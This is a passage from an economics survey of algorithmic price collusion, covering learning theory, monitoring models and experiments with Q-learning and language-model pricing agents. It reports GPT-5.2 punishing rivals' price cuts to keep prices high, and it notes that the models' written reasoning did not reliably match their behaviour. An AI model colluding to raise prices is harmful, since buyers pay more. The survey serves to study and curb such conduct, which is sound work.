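Firms are more likely to give instructions to an existing model than to train a small one. Tran and Yu tested nine such models in the pricing game, and only GPT-5.2 punished. Most of the others responded to a price cut no more than a firm maximising its current profit would. Qwen3-32B responded somewhat more, but it did the same when it was instructed to care only about the current period.

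GPT-5.2 received Fish and colleagues' first prompt and reasoned at length before each decision. It matched 10% price cuts in full, whereas a firm maximising current profit would have matched only 37% of the cut. Its notes contained rules such as "match the cut immediately next round (do not undercut)".

It rarely reached a stable high price, though. Only two of eight sessions settled at cartel-like prices, with profits of about 1.5 times the competitive level. Another settled above the monopoly price, with profits below the competitive level. Two settled at low prices, in one the two firms charged very different prices, and in the other two, prices were still falling when the session ended after 100 periods. Average profits were not significantly above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues' main runs were three times as long, so some of these sessions might have settled if they had run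 longer.

Tran and Yu went back to one of the two cartel-like sessions and changed the sentence about the goal so that only current profit counted. The model had the same price history and written plan to match cuts, but it now followed only 40% of a cut on average, about what would maximise its current profit. This is the best evidence so far that a language model punishes because its goal includes future profits. But it comes from a single session with four forced cuts, and they chose that session because its prices were high.

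It also does not establish that the threat makes price cuts unprofitable. A price cut in the session lost about as much when the rival cared only about current profit, partly because the cheating firm itself charged different prices afterwards. No one calculated the best reply to GPT-5.2, although Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did this for Q-learning agents. A language model's response can depend on a long history and on its own notes, so there is no small table of situations to search.

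What the models write does not reliably show whether they punish. GPT-5.2 retaliated, and it mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. Other models mentioned them in up to 16% of responses but did not retaliate. Even GPT-5.2 stopped following its written plan when its goal changed.

GPT-5.2 was the newest model in the pricing audit, which did not cover the most advanced models from other companies. GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-20b were the only OpenAI models tested there at high reasoning effort, and gpt-oss-20b did not punish. More reasoning is therefore not enough by itself to make a model punish, but the results for weaker models are weak evidence of what the stronger models of late 2026 would do.

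### A trading market with no enforcers

Tran and Yu repeated the audit in a *Kyle market*, a standard model of trading on private information. Two traders know what an asset is worth, while other people place random orders. A market maker sees only the total of all orders and uses it to set the price. Larger orders move the price against the two traders, so they can both earn more if they both order less. In the competitive equilibrium, each orders 0.71 units per unit of the asset's value. As a cartel, they would each order 0.53 and earn an eighth more.

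Q-learning agents reached an outcome 86% of the way from competition to a cartel. But when one of them traded more aggressively, its rival never reacted, and the deviation was profitable. Agents that considered only current-period profit, so that the threat of punishment could not deter them, traded even less aggressively. The agents held back because of a flaw in how they learned. Random orders from other traders sometimes made a large order look unprofitable, and the agents then stopped trying it.

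Language models could also look like a cartel by accident. After training against itself, Qwen3-0.6B sometimes ordered one unit per unit of value, a number it could copy from its prompt. In one version of the market, this earned about as much as a cartel would, but the model placed the same orders when it had no rival.

Models without special training mostly failed to adjust their orders to the volume of random trading. The same pair could therefore appear very competitive when there was little random trading and more restrained than a cartel when there was a lot. GPT-5.5, the newest model in this market, played almost exactly the competitive equilibrium. Only two of 140 tests of traders without instructions to punish showed a significant response, about as many as chance would produce.

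Letting the traders exchange messages did not help them collude. Qwen3-8B often proposed acting together, but it never threatened its partner or responded to a deviation. These markets are very simple, and longer negotiations might produce different results.

### How easily high prices break down

Most experiments pair identical agents, while real competitors may use different models and pursue different goals. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, measured how such differences affect prices. They used agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1, whose prompts told them how far ahead to look:

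| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one that looks only at the present | 10% |
| Two patient agents, one with less data on its rival's prices | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning agent that keeps learning | 8% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning agent with a frozen policy | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
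| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Keppo and colleagues link the effects of patience and data to the theory of punishment. An impatient firm has more to gain from cutting its price, and a firm that cannot see its rival's price cannot reliably punish a cut. But they measured prices without forcing any deviations, so other explanations remain possible. Two agents that looked only at the present charged about the competitive price. If a patient agent and an impatient one each kept its usual price and ignored the other, for example, their average would be about 11% above the competitive level, close to the observed 10%.

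The larger model set a price and the smaller one followed, which kept prices high, although the models took longer to settle. Using different models therefore does not guarantee competition. The main results also held in further tests with GPT-5-mini.

Prices also depend on how a company connects a model to its market. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies sellers of identical products, where the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Agents that saw the full history of both firms' prices and set a new price every period could keep prices high. Agents that saw only a summary of their own profits, and occasionally chose the probability of charging each price, moved towards the competitive price.

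When the two kinds of agent met, one sometimes set a high price and the other learned to stay just below it. The first then briefly lowered its price to win back customers before raising it again. Both firms' prices could remain above cost despite this frequent undercutting, so in this case too, high prices do not imply that a threat prevents price cuts.

### Lowering prices without finding the threat

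Training a model to pursue its own interest can lower prices. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) used examples from simple games such as the prisoner's dilemma to train two versions of GPT-4o: a self-interested version that maximises its own payoff, and a moral version that gives weight to what would happen if everyone acted as it did. With a prompt that favoured high prices, the original model charged close to the monopoly price, the self-interested version charged less, and the moral version charged least, though still more than the competitive price. With a prompt that emphasised competition, the self-interested version charged the competitive price and the moral version charged less than that.

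This suggests that part of the original model's high price came from a general tendency to cooperate. The evidence is not conclusive because the training games were short and so rewarded immediate self-interest, whereas a self-interested firm that expects to meet its rival repeatedly may have good reason to keep its price high.

Garra compared three ways of bringing prices down. A warning in the prompt lowered prices, but some stayed above the competitive level. The second method subtracted expected damages from the agents' profits, following a model by Harrington in which damages rise with the harm from high prices. This brought prices close to the competitive level, even with the prompt that had produced the highest prices. Adding another active seller had the strongest effect, pushing prices below the competitive benchmark for that market. The evidence is preliminary because it comes from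 a single model whose prices were not very high to begin with.

Expected damages make high prices less profitable whether or not a threat of punishment sustains them. A rule against retaliation would affect GPT-5.2 when it matches price cuts, but not two agents that always charge twice their cost and never respond to each other.

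## Whether credible threats can be learned by agents that keep changing

The tests in which Q-learning agents failed to play best replies used frozen policies, but a firm would often let its pricing program keep learning. Such continued learning conflicts with the fourth premise, that strategies are fixed.

In one sense, a learning agent has a fixed strategy, because its learning rule turns every history of prices and profits into a next price and never changes. Two learning rules can therefore be in equilibrium with each other. Q-learning sometimes isn't in equilibrium, since den Boer and colleagues found that a firm could earn more by switching to Exp3. The agent's *policy*, the price that its current estimates favour in each situation, does change over time. A threat is part of the policy, so it can disappear while the learning rule stays the same.

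### A moving target

Suppose firms A and B now set prices simultaneously, with the same profits as before and a discount factor of 0.9. They normally price high. If either departs from the plan, both price low for two periods and then return to the high price. Any departure during those periods restarts the two periods of low prices. The firms need to remember only the last two periods to follow this plan.

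If both firms follow this policy, keeping the price high is worth $2/(1-0.9)=20$ in total discounted profit. Cutting it once is worth

$$3+0.9+0.81+0.729\times 20=19.29.$$

A Q-learning agent with accurate estimates would therefore keep its price high, by a margin of 0.71.

Now suppose B tries the low price as an experiment. A earns nothing in that period and then goes through two periods of low prices, so its new estimate for the high price is only 16.29. With the learning rate of 0.15 used earlier, A's entry for the high price falls from 20 to 19.44. If B experiments again the next time A is in the same situation, the entry falls to 18.97, below its entry of 19.29 for cutting the price. A's policy is now to cut its price, although neither firm has found a better plan. B's estimates are then out of date as well, because they reflect A's old policy.

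Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, describe Q-learning as misspecified for games because its estimates depend only on the agent's own actions, while the agent's profits also depend on its rival's actions. The problem extends beyond Q-learning. Bichler and colleagues recount that in some games no learning rule leads to a Nash equilibrium if each agent adjusts without knowing the others' payoffs.

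### A folk theorem for learners

*The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that Q-learning agents can keep a credible threat. The agents in the proof discount future profits, see every action and remember a fixed number of past rounds.

The first part of the result concerns equilibria, not learning. An SPE is *strict* if every departure from it makes the departing agent worse off, whatever has happened before. If the agents are patient enough, some strict SPE with a fixed memory length comes as close as we like to any given feasible payoffs that exceed each agent's adversarial value, calculated for opponents who do not randomise. The proof takes an equilibrium from Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian and lengthens its punishments by one period, so that departing makes an agent worse off instead of merely no better off. The two-period punishment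 in the example is strict at any discount factor above about 0.62.

The second part adds learning. If the agents' Q-tables start close enough to those of a strict SPE, and they learn and experiment slowly enough, then with high probability their policies never change. Strictness guarantees a gap between the best and second-best entries in every row of the table. In the example, the smallest gap is 0.71. The proof assumes every entry starts within a quarter of the smallest gap of its correct value. It then shows that, with high probability, the error never exceeds half that gap, so the best price in each row stays the best.

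The danger is two experiments in quick succession, as when B's experiments changed A's policy. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues let the probability of an experiment in period $t$ fall in proportion to $1/t$. The sum $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots$ grows without limit, so the agents never stop experimenting. But the probability of two experiments close together falls like $1/t^2$, which has a finite sum, so if experiments are rare enough from the start, such a pair is unlikely ever to occur. The learning rate for each entry also falls with every visit, so an isolated experiment does little damage.

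The proof requires extremely slow learning. For firms A and B, its conditions rule out a second experiment within about 850 visits to the same situation. For the policies to stay unchanged with 90% probability, the number that scales both the learning rate and the experiments must be below about three millionths. The chance that either firm experiments even once in the first million periods is then less than 1 in 10,000, and the tables hardly change. The proof's bounds are crude, so the result may well hold for faster learners. But the proof only covers agents whose policies are much closer to frozen than those in the 2020 experiment, where the learning rate stayed at 0.15.

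The result is also local, so it shows which equilibria can persist but not which ones agents will reach. Always pricing low is a strict SPE too, and learners that start near it stay there just as reliably. Like the original folk theorem, the version for learners therefore can't be used to predict whether firms will collude. The theorems also do not establish the claim, in Askenazi-Golan and colleagues' conclusion, that standard algorithms are "prone to discover" these equilibria. The paper leaves for future work the size of each equilibrium's *basin of attraction*, the set of starting points from which learning leads to it. In the experiments with 15 prices, both agents were playing best replies in only one of 1,024 pairs, which suggests that agents may rarely reach these equilibria.

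High prices may end even if the policies persist. The theorem concerns discounted profit from the start of learning, when experiments are unlikely, and discounting makes later periods negligible. Two agents whose tables encode a grim trigger could keep those tables forever, but the first experiment by either would lead to low prices that only a simultaneous experiment by both could end.

When agents experiment, short punishments sustain high prices much better than the grim trigger does. Suppose each firm picks the wrong price by accident in 1% of periods. With the grim trigger, high prices last about 50 periods on average, and it then takes about 10,000 periods for an accident to restore them. Both prices are high only about 0.5% of the time. With the two-period punishment, both are high about 94% of the time. Agents that keep experimenting therefore need temporary punishments to sustain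 high prices.

Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove a similar result for learners that adjust the probabilities of their strategies in whichever direction raises profit. The strategies these learners reach may differ from the original equilibrium in what they prescribe after histories that never occur. Threats are instructions for such histories, so this result gives a stronger guarantee about the path of play than about the threats that support it.

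### Why the result does not carry over to long-run averages

The folk theorem for learners needs strict equilibria, and there are almost none with long-run average rewards. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* does not include the argument for this, which is short.

Suppose every agent follows a deterministic strategy with finite memory. The market's position and the agents' memories can then be in only finitely many joint states, so play eventually settles into a repeating cycle once all agents stick to their strategies. If one agent, A, departs from its strategy finitely many times while the others follow theirs, only finitely many cycles can result, and one of them gives A the lowest average reward.

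Once play is in that worst cycle, let A depart one more time and then return to its strategy. Play ends in a cycle that is also on the list, so A's average cannot be lower than before. The extra departure costs A nothing, and the equilibrium is therefore not strict. The argument requires only that A has a choice of actions somewhere on the worst cycle, as a firm that can still change its price always does. (With infinite memory, each departure could lead to a slightly worse outcome than the last, so no outcome would be the worst.)

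With a grim trigger, A's worst cycle is permanent low pricing. If A raises its price once during that cycle, it loses one unit of profit, but its long-run average does not change. With the two-period punishment, prices always return to the high level, so a single departure never lowers the average. All the gaps that protected the discounted learners are therefore zero.

An agent that estimated only long-run averages would then see a tie in every row of its table. If it broke every tie in favour of the low price, it would earn 3, 1 and 1 in a repeating cycle, an average of 5/3 instead of 2. The table does not show this loss because a single price cut leaves the long-run average unchanged, and only cutting every time lowers it.

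The problem appears gradually as firms become more patient. The table below gives the gap for the two-period punishment, on a scale where a steady profit of 2 is worth 2. The proof allows at most one experiment in the number of visits to a situation shown in the last column.

| Discount factor | Smallest gap | Visits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.071 | 850 |
| 0.99 | 0.0097 | 62,000 |
| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 6 million |

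Agents trained on average profit may still be able to keep a threat. Frick's agents compare each period's profit with the long-run average, so a price cut gains one unit and then loses one in each of the next two periods, a net loss of one. This comparison restores the gap by making finite losses count, as the overtaking criterion does. A folk theorem for such agents would still need a different proof, because the existing one also uses discounting to shrink an error in one estimate before it passes to the next.

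The first and fourth premises therefore conflict. Credible threats were easy to find for agents with fixed strategies because those agents were indifferent to finite losses, but a learner will keep to its plan only if those losses matter to it.

### What average-reward learning guarantees

Learning methods for long-run averages exist, and some have strong guarantees. *A Payoff-Based Policy Gradient Method in Stochastic Games with Long-Run Average Payoffs* (Zhang and Mu, 2024) presents one in which each agent needs to observe only the current state, its own actions and its own rewards. The agent changes its policy slightly in a random direction and keeps the changed policy long enough to measure its average reward. It then moves its policy in that direction by an amount proportional to the measured reward. Over many random directions, these moves add up to a step towards higher reward. The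 agents partly restore the fourth premise by holding their policies fixed while they measure.

If all agents use this method, their policies converge to a Nash equilibrium with probability one under two conditions. The first is that play keeps mixing through the same states whatever policies the agents use, so that long-run averages do not depend on where play starts. Under this condition, an agent that cannot improve its average with a small policy change cannot improve it with a large one either. The second condition is, roughly, that one equilibrium attracts the learning process from every starting point and no other equilibrium repels it.

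Both conditions exclude the cases that matter for collusion. These agents act only on the current state, so they can make threats only if the state includes past prices. If both firms play grim trigger in such a game, their long-run average reward is 2 if they start with high prices and 1 if they start with low ones, which violates the first condition. The second condition fails if competition and collusion are both stable, because a learning process that moves toward one of them from every starting point cannot also stay near the other. Zhang and Mu's guarantee is valuable for games with a single stable outcome, but it gives no reason to expect that agents will learn to punish.

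### Undercutting that nobody tries

Learners can also reach high prices without threats. Hartline's survey *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) attributes the high prices in simulations either to agents that learn tit-for-tat, which means copying the rival's last move, or to statistical mistakes. In the simplest such mistake, an agent never learns that undercutting is profitable.

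Chica and colleagues give exact conditions under which Q-learning agents become stuck at a high price when exploration ends. Suppose firms A and B remember one period and have a discount factor of 0.9. The high price must have the highest entry in two rows of each firm's Q-table: the row for the state when exploration ends and the row for the state where both firms have just priced high. In the second row, the entry for the low price must be no more than 20, the value of both firms pricing high forever.

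If both conditions hold, the firms price high from then on. The entry for the high price moves towards 20, while the entry for the low price stays fixed because neither firm charges it again. That entry might be zero, even though always undercutting a rival that always prices high would be worth 30. The conditions concern only the firms' estimates when they stop exploring, and those estimates can be badly wrong.

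Either a favourable random starting table or the lucky series of experiments described earlier can produce this lock-in. With 15 prices, the chance that both firms choose a given high price in the first period alone is 1 in 225. Abada and co-authors found that enough exploration can prevent lock-in, but exploration is costly, and a firm has little reason to do it while its profits are high.

### Errors that move together

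Agents that keep exploring can still misjudge undercutting if their mistakes are correlated. Banchio and Mantegazza study this in Q-learners that have no memory of past prices and so cannot punish anyone. Each agent keeps one estimate for each price and experiments at a constant rate.

While both firms price high, each occasionally tries the low price and finds that it earns a high profit. Eventually one firm, say A, comes to prefer the low price and switches. B's profit from the high price collapses, so B soon switches too. The low price now earns little, and both firms' estimates for it fall quickly. They rarely try the high price during this phase, so their estimates for it still reflect the time when both were charging it. The high price soon looks better again, and both firms return to it at about the same time.

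Banchio and Mantegazza call this *spontaneous coupling*. They analyse a continuous-time approximation of learning in which both agents start with the same estimates. Coupling is possible only if the agents experiment less often than a threshold rate, which depends on how attractive cooperation is. Their game can be rescaled to give the profits of firms A and B, for which the threshold is about 29%. If the firms experiment 10% of the time, they can settle into a pattern in which both prefer the high price about 94% of the time. From other starting estimates, they settle on the low price.

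The assumption of identical starting estimates is strong, but Banchio and Mantegazza find similar, though more chaotic, behaviour without it. A more serious objection is that coupling depends on agents updating only their estimate for the price they just charged. An agent that can work out what its other prices would have earned against the rival's actual price can update all its estimates at the same speed. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that such agents learn the dominant action whenever there is one. In their two-price example, each firm earns 1 if both charge 2, and 0.625 if both charge 0.5. A firm that undercuts earns 1.25. Agents that update one estimate at a time can stay at the high price, while agents that update both always end at the low one. A seller that sees its rival's prices and has a good model of demand could also update all its estimates.

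They regard coupling as a form of collusion because it produces the same prices as a cartel with occasional price wars. But here a phase of low prices begins when a firm finds the low price more profitable and ends when both firms' estimates change, so it isn't a punishment.

Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, study a related error. Their sellers estimate demand from noisy sales data, and some of them, which they call oblivious, leave out their rivals' prices. In one of their markets, two sellers with no costs each sell

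$$2.5-p+0.4\,p'$$

units per period, plus noise, where $p$ is the seller's own price and $p'$ its rival's. The equilibrium price is 1.56, and the price that maximises joint revenue is 2.08.

Suppose that whenever a seller raised its price by one unit in the past, its rival's price happened to rise by $\rho$. An oblivious seller attributes the combined effect on sales to its own price, so it underestimates how many customers a higher price would lose. If both sellers make this mistake, they are content to stay at a price of

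$$\frac{2.5}{1.6-0.4\rho}.$$

This is the equilibrium price if $\rho=0$ and the joint-revenue price if $\rho=1$. If $\rho=0.5$, it is 1.79.

Wu and Zeevi find that when exploration shrinks over time, prices can settle at a range of levels. In three simulated runs of the same market, prices ended near the competitive level, near the collusive level and in between. When independent exploration continues at a steady rate, the correlation fades from the data and prices converge to the competitive level.

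They also doubt that firms would keep ignoring each other's prices. If one of these oblivious sellers explores much more than the rest, it learns well while the others keep losing revenue, which pushes everyone to explore more. A seller that includes its rivals' prices in its model earns more than one that does not, and its presence makes the market converge to the competitive outcome. Oblivious learning can therefore lead to high prices, but this result is not robust, at least when sellers can observe their rivals' prices and are free to improve their models.

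### One fixed seller and one learner

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe a market in which a learner faces a seller with a fixed distribution of prices. This case is harder to dismiss as a mistake, because the two algorithms are in approximate equilibrium: neither seller could gain more than a negligible amount by switching to another algorithm. The learner must have *no regret*, meaning that its long-run average profit is at least what any single price would have earned against the same rival prices.

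A simple case shows why prices stay high. Production costs nothing, buyers pay at most 1, and the cheaper seller gets every sale, so the competitive price is close to zero. Suppose the fixed seller draws its price uniformly at random between 0 and 1. If the learner charges $p$, it wins with probability $1-p$ and earns $p(1-p)$ on average, which is highest at $p=1/2$. Once it has learned to charge 1/2, it earns 1/4 on average. The fixed seller undercuts it half the time, at an average price of 1/4, and so earns 1/8 on average. Buyers pay 3/8 on average.

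Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that when one seller uses any no-regret learning algorithm, prices stay well above the competitive level as long as the other seller earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random. Their proof guarantees the other seller only about 1% of the monopoly profit, but their calculations suggest that with the best fixed price distribution, each seller earns about 37% of the monopoly profit and buyers pay about 0.74.

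The equilibrium itself needs a slightly stronger condition, which is that the learner also could not have earned more by replacing one of its prices with another every time it charged that price. A fixed seller facing such a learner can do almost no better with any other algorithm, even one that responds to prices.

High prices here depend on one seller not learning. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also prove that prices become competitive if both sellers use *mean-based* algorithms, which rarely choose a price that has performed clearly worse than another on average. Their bound on how many rounds this takes is enormous even for 20 prices. Bichler and colleagues prove convergence to the equilibrium price, or one close to it, for several standard models of demand. In their experiments, though, prices quickly became competitive when sellers used different algorithms. Prices stayed high only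 when a few sellers all used the same version of Q-learning or of UCB, an algorithm that favours prices it has seldom tried.

The equilibrium may still contain a threat. If the fixed seller always charged slightly less than 1/2, it would win every sale at first, but the learner would then learn to undercut it. This response is in the learner's own interest, and it makes permanent undercutting unprofitable for the fixed seller. The learner's adaptation therefore acts as a punishment, even though nobody programmed one.

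The response can also be very slow. A mean-based learner bases its choices on its whole history, so it would barely react to the one-period price cut in a forced-deviation test. A seller that cares about its long-run average would still be deterred, because the delay does not affect that average.

If only the fixed seller is responsible, as Hartline argues, a regulator would have to act against that seller to keep prices competitive. Hartline expects this to be difficult in practice. A seller that manipulates the market with a fixed distribution of prices may look just like one that has never tried to optimise its prices.

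## Threats when price cuts cannot be seen clearly

The threats described so far rely on the theory's second premise, that every agent sees every departure. This is false in many markets, for example where suppliers give customers secret discounts.

Economists distinguish three kinds of monitoring. Under *perfect monitoring*, agents see all of one another's actions. Under *imperfect public monitoring*, they all see the same noisy signal, such as a market price that depends partly on chance. Under *private monitoring*, each sees a different signal, such as its own sales.

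Noise also makes a credible threat harder to define, because a subgame can start only where all agents know what has happened. With a public signal, theorists usually study strategies that depend only on past signals. These strategies form a *perfect public equilibrium* if they are a Nash equilibrium after every sequence of signals. With private signals, theorists use *sequential equilibrium*, which specifies both the agents' strategies and what each agent believes the others have seen and done.

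### Price wars although nobody cheated

Edward Green and Robert Porter (1984) developed the standard model of collusion under a noisy public signal with a railway cartel in mind. Firms choose how much to produce and see only the market price, which also depends on random demand. They restrict output as long as the price stays above a trigger level. If it falls below, they all produce more for a fixed number of periods, then restrict output again.

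In equilibrium no firm cheats, so the firms know that weak demand caused every price war. They still have to fight these wars, because if they forgave low prices, a firm could overproduce and blame the low price on weak demand.

Suppose firms A and B set prices simultaneously, with the same profits as before, but cannot see each other's price. They see a public signal that is bad in 10% of periods if both charge the high price, and in 60% if one of them cuts its price. After a bad signal, both charge the low price for $T$ periods and then return to the high price.

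If neither cheats, a bad signal arrives after 10 periods of high prices on average. A firm that cuts its price whenever it should price high earns 3 instead of 2, but a bad signal then arrives after only 5/3 periods on average. The long-run averages are

$$\text{no cheating: }\frac{20+T}{10+T},\qquad\qquad \text{cheating: }\frac{5+T}{5/3+T}.$$

With a two-period price war, cheating earns an average of 1.91 per period, more than the 1.83 from cooperating. Extending the war to three periods makes the threat work, because cheating then earns 1.71 and cooperating earns 1.77. Prices are then low in 3 of every 13 periods on average, even though nobody cheats, because false alarms also start price wars. A grim trigger would earn the agents much less, since the first false alarm would end high prices permanently.

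If the firms discount future profits at all and always price alike, no public strategy can give them more than 1.8. Cheating gains a firm one unit and raises the chance of a bad signal by one half, so a bad signal must reduce each firm's future profits by at least two units to deter it. Bad signals arrive in 10% of periods even if nobody cheats, so this punishment lowers each firm's profit by at least 0.2 per period on average. *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2007) describes a similar result by Radner, Myerson and Maskin for two business partners who observe only whether their venture succeeds. The partners' best equilibrium payoff stays a fixed amount below the payoff from full cooperation, however patient they are.

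### Knowing whom to punish

False alarms are so expensive here because the signal does not show which firm cheated, so the punishment has to hurt both. If the signal pointed to firm A, the firms could shift some future profit from A to firm B, for example by letting B undercut A for a while. This would punish A and lower total profits less than a price war would.

Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin used this idea in 1994 to prove a folk theorem for public signals. If the signals are informative enough and the agents patient enough, perfect public equilibria can sustain any payoffs strictly inside the set of feasible payoffs above the adversarial values. "Informative enough" means, roughly, two things:

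- Each action of an agent changes the probabilities of the signals in a way that no mixture of its other actions could imitate.
- For any two agents, departures by one change these probabilities differently from departures by the other.

The agents' interests must also differ enough that they can reward one agent without rewarding the others, as in Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem for perfect monitoring.

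For two firms with two prices each, the second condition requires one pattern of signals if nobody cuts, another if A cuts and a third if B cuts. None of the three may be a weighted combination of the other two. A signal that can only be good or bad cannot satisfy this, so the theorem does not apply to the example.

Sannikov and Skrzypacz describe how the lysine cartel first agreed on a target price, but could not tell which member was responsible when the price fell. The members then had their trade association collect each company's sales every month, and a company that had sold more than its quota had to buy from those that had sold less. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2004), in *Collusion under Monitoring of Sales*, show why it may be necessary to single out a company. In the markets they study, where sales are public but prices are secret, punishments that treat all firms alike cannot sustain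 any collusion.

### Counting bad signals over long periods

Firms that care only about long-run averages can exceed the limit of 1.8, even with a signal that is only good or bad. They count bad signals over a long *review period*, rather than reacting to each one, and start a price war only if there are too many. The war lasts as long as the review did. A firm that cheats throughout a review gains one unit per period, then loses one per period in the war that almost certainly follows.

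Each price cut adds half a bad signal on average. The last column shows how many cuts would raise the expected number of bad signals to the threshold.

| Length of review | Bad signals expected if nobody cuts | War if there are more than | Chance of a false alarm | Cuts that reach the threshold on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 periods | 10 | 20 | 0.08% | 20 (20% of periods) |
| 10,000 periods | 1,000 | 1,100 | 0.05% | 200 (2% of periods) |

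Both thresholds are 3.3 standard deviations above the expected number, so false alarms are about equally rare. But the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the review's length, from 3 to 30, so the threshold can be much tighter relative to length in the longer review. A firm that cuts its price in 20% of periods starts a price war slightly less than half the time in a short review and almost always in a long one.

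Some cheating remains profitable in a review of any fixed length, because a firm can adapt to the signals so far. If there have been at most 10 bad signals after 90 of 100 periods, the firm can cut its price in all the remaining periods without risking a price war. A count that low occurs about 70% of the time if nobody has cheated. But if each review is somewhat longer than the last, the share of periods in which a firm can safely cheat shrinks to zero, and so does the chance of a false alarm. Always pricing high is then a best reply for firms that care about long-run averages, and both earn 2 on average. The threat is also credible, because pricing low is each firm's best reply during a price war.

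Even slight impatience weakens these reviews. With a discount factor of 0.999, a profit 10,000 periods away has a weight of about 0.00005, so a price war that starts after the longer review barely deters price cuts. As with the growing punishments under perfect monitoring, a scheme that works perfectly for long-run averages can fail for agents that are very patient but still discount future profits.

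### Why frequent moves can destroy collusion

If firms see each other's prices, changing prices more often helps them collude, because they can punish a cut sooner. Sannikov and Skrzypacz prove that moving more often can instead make collusion harder when monitoring is noisy. In their model, two firms sell identical products, choose their output and see a price that depends on total output and continuous random noise. As the time between moves shrinks to zero, the highest profit the firms can sustain falls to the competitive level. This holds even if they treat each other differently or pay each other compensation.

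A shorter period reduces both the gain from cheating in that period and the information about whether anyone cheated, but the loss of information matters more. Suppose that cheating lowers the average price over an hour by one standard deviation of its noise. Suppose also that deterring it requires the chance of a price war to rise by 10 percentage points per hour of cheating. For each period length, we can work out the trigger price that achieves this and how often it would cause a war by mistake:

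| Time between moves | Effect of cheating on the average price, in standard deviations | Required rise in the chance of war per period | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 | 10 percentage points | 0.014 |
| 36 seconds | 0.1 | 0.1 percentage points | 0.28 |
| 0.36 seconds | 0.01 | 0.001 percentage points | 2.6 |

Firms that move once an hour would start a price war by mistake about once every 73 hours, while firms that move every 0.36 seconds would start one about every 23 minutes, often enough to eliminate the gains from collusion.

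The faster firms cannot solve this by reviewing a whole hour of prices together. Sannikov and Skrzypacz explain that each firm would react to prices during that hour, producing more if a price war had become unlikely and less if one seemed close. Each would also expect the other to cut back to help prevent a war, so both would overproduce from the start.

The result depends on the kind of news. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce showed earlier that limited collusion can survive very frequent moves if cheating makes sudden bad news more likely, but that collusion fails if cheating only makes good news less likely.

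The impossibility result also depends on patience. Sannikov and Skrzypacz find that firms can get close to full collusion if the time between moves stays fixed and the interest rate falls to zero. The price noise in their model is normally distributed, so a sufficiently extreme price is almost conclusive evidence of cheating, and patient firms can start price wars only after such prices. A signal that is only good or bad is never that conclusive. The impossibility result therefore does not apply to agents that maximize only their long-run average rewards, but it may apply to software that resets prices every second for a company with an ordinary interest rate.

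### When each firm sees a different signal

Now suppose A and B each receive their own signal, with the same probabilities as before but independently of each other. When both set high prices, exactly one firm gets a bad signal in 18% of periods, and both do in only 1%. If each responds to its own bad signals with three periods of low prices, a price war will usually start with one firm cutting its price while the other still expects high prices.

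The threat is also harder to make credible. In equilibrium A expects B to price high, so A attributes a bad signal to bad luck. B probably received a good signal. If A starts a price war, it will probably cause bad signals for B and provoke a second war, so A may prefer to ignore its signal. But if both firms ignore bad signals, the threat no longer deters price cuts.

Firms can sometimes collude even when they cannot see price cuts clearly. *Efficient Collusion with Private Monitoring* (Kosenok, 2005) shows that a slightly modified grim trigger can keep two firms at the cartel's output if the range of possible signals is not too large. *Collusion Enforcement with Private Information and Private Monitoring* (Chan and Zhang, 2012) describes how a cartel could enforce an agreement without observing any firm's prices, sales or costs.

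Askenazi-Golan and colleagues extend their analysis of learning agents to noisy signals and conclude that such agents can reach perfect public equilibria. When signals are private, however, they find that the strategies agents can learn do not correspond neatly to sequential equilibria.

### Q-learning agents that see only the market price

In *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (2021), Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues put Q-learning agents into a version of Green and Porter's market. They kept the discount factor and learning settings from their 2020 pricing experiment. Two agents each choose one of 15 output levels from 70 to 105. The price is either 290 or 310, with equal probability, minus total output. Each agent produces 100 in the competitive equilibrium and would produce 75 in a cartel.

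Each agent remembers only the last price. If both produce 75 and demand is low, the price is 140. It is also 140 if demand is high and one agent produces 95, so the agents cannot tell from the price alone whether anyone cheated.

Over 1,000 sessions, the agents' profits were 76% of the way from the competitive to the cartel level. With the same random demand but visible outputs, the figure was 80%. Calzolari and colleagues also compared versions without random demand, to separate the effect of poor monitoring from the effects of uncertainty and of a smaller table. They estimate that poor monitoring lowered the figure by about 9 percentage points. With five demand levels from 250 to 350, profits were still 72% of the way to the cartel level, compared with 84% when outputs were visible.

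A one-period memory rules out Green and Porter's strategy. A price war keeps the price low, so an agent that remembers only the last price could not tell when to end it. Instead, the trained agents on average produce slightly more the lower the last price was. This response is mild enough for the price to rise again, which makes the next response milder, so the war fades out. When Calzolari and colleagues forced one agent to produce more for a period, the other also raised its output, and both gradually returned to their old levels. A fall in demand set off the same response.

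This is good evidence that noisy prices do not prevent Q-learning agents from retaliating, but weaker evidence that retaliation deters cheating. The smooth response is an average over 1,000 sessions, and individual pairs' strategies vary widely. The test also covers only a single deviation, like the forced-deviation tests with visible prices, so a longer plan of deviation might still be profitable.

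Other changes had modest effects. Profits were 73% of the way to the cartel level with three firms and 67% with four. Remembering three past prices instead of one lowered the figure for two firms to 65%, probably because the larger table is harder to learn. When Calzolari and colleagues paired agents with new partners, the figure fell to about 40% but rose back above 60% within a few thousand periods.

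### Traders who hide in the noise

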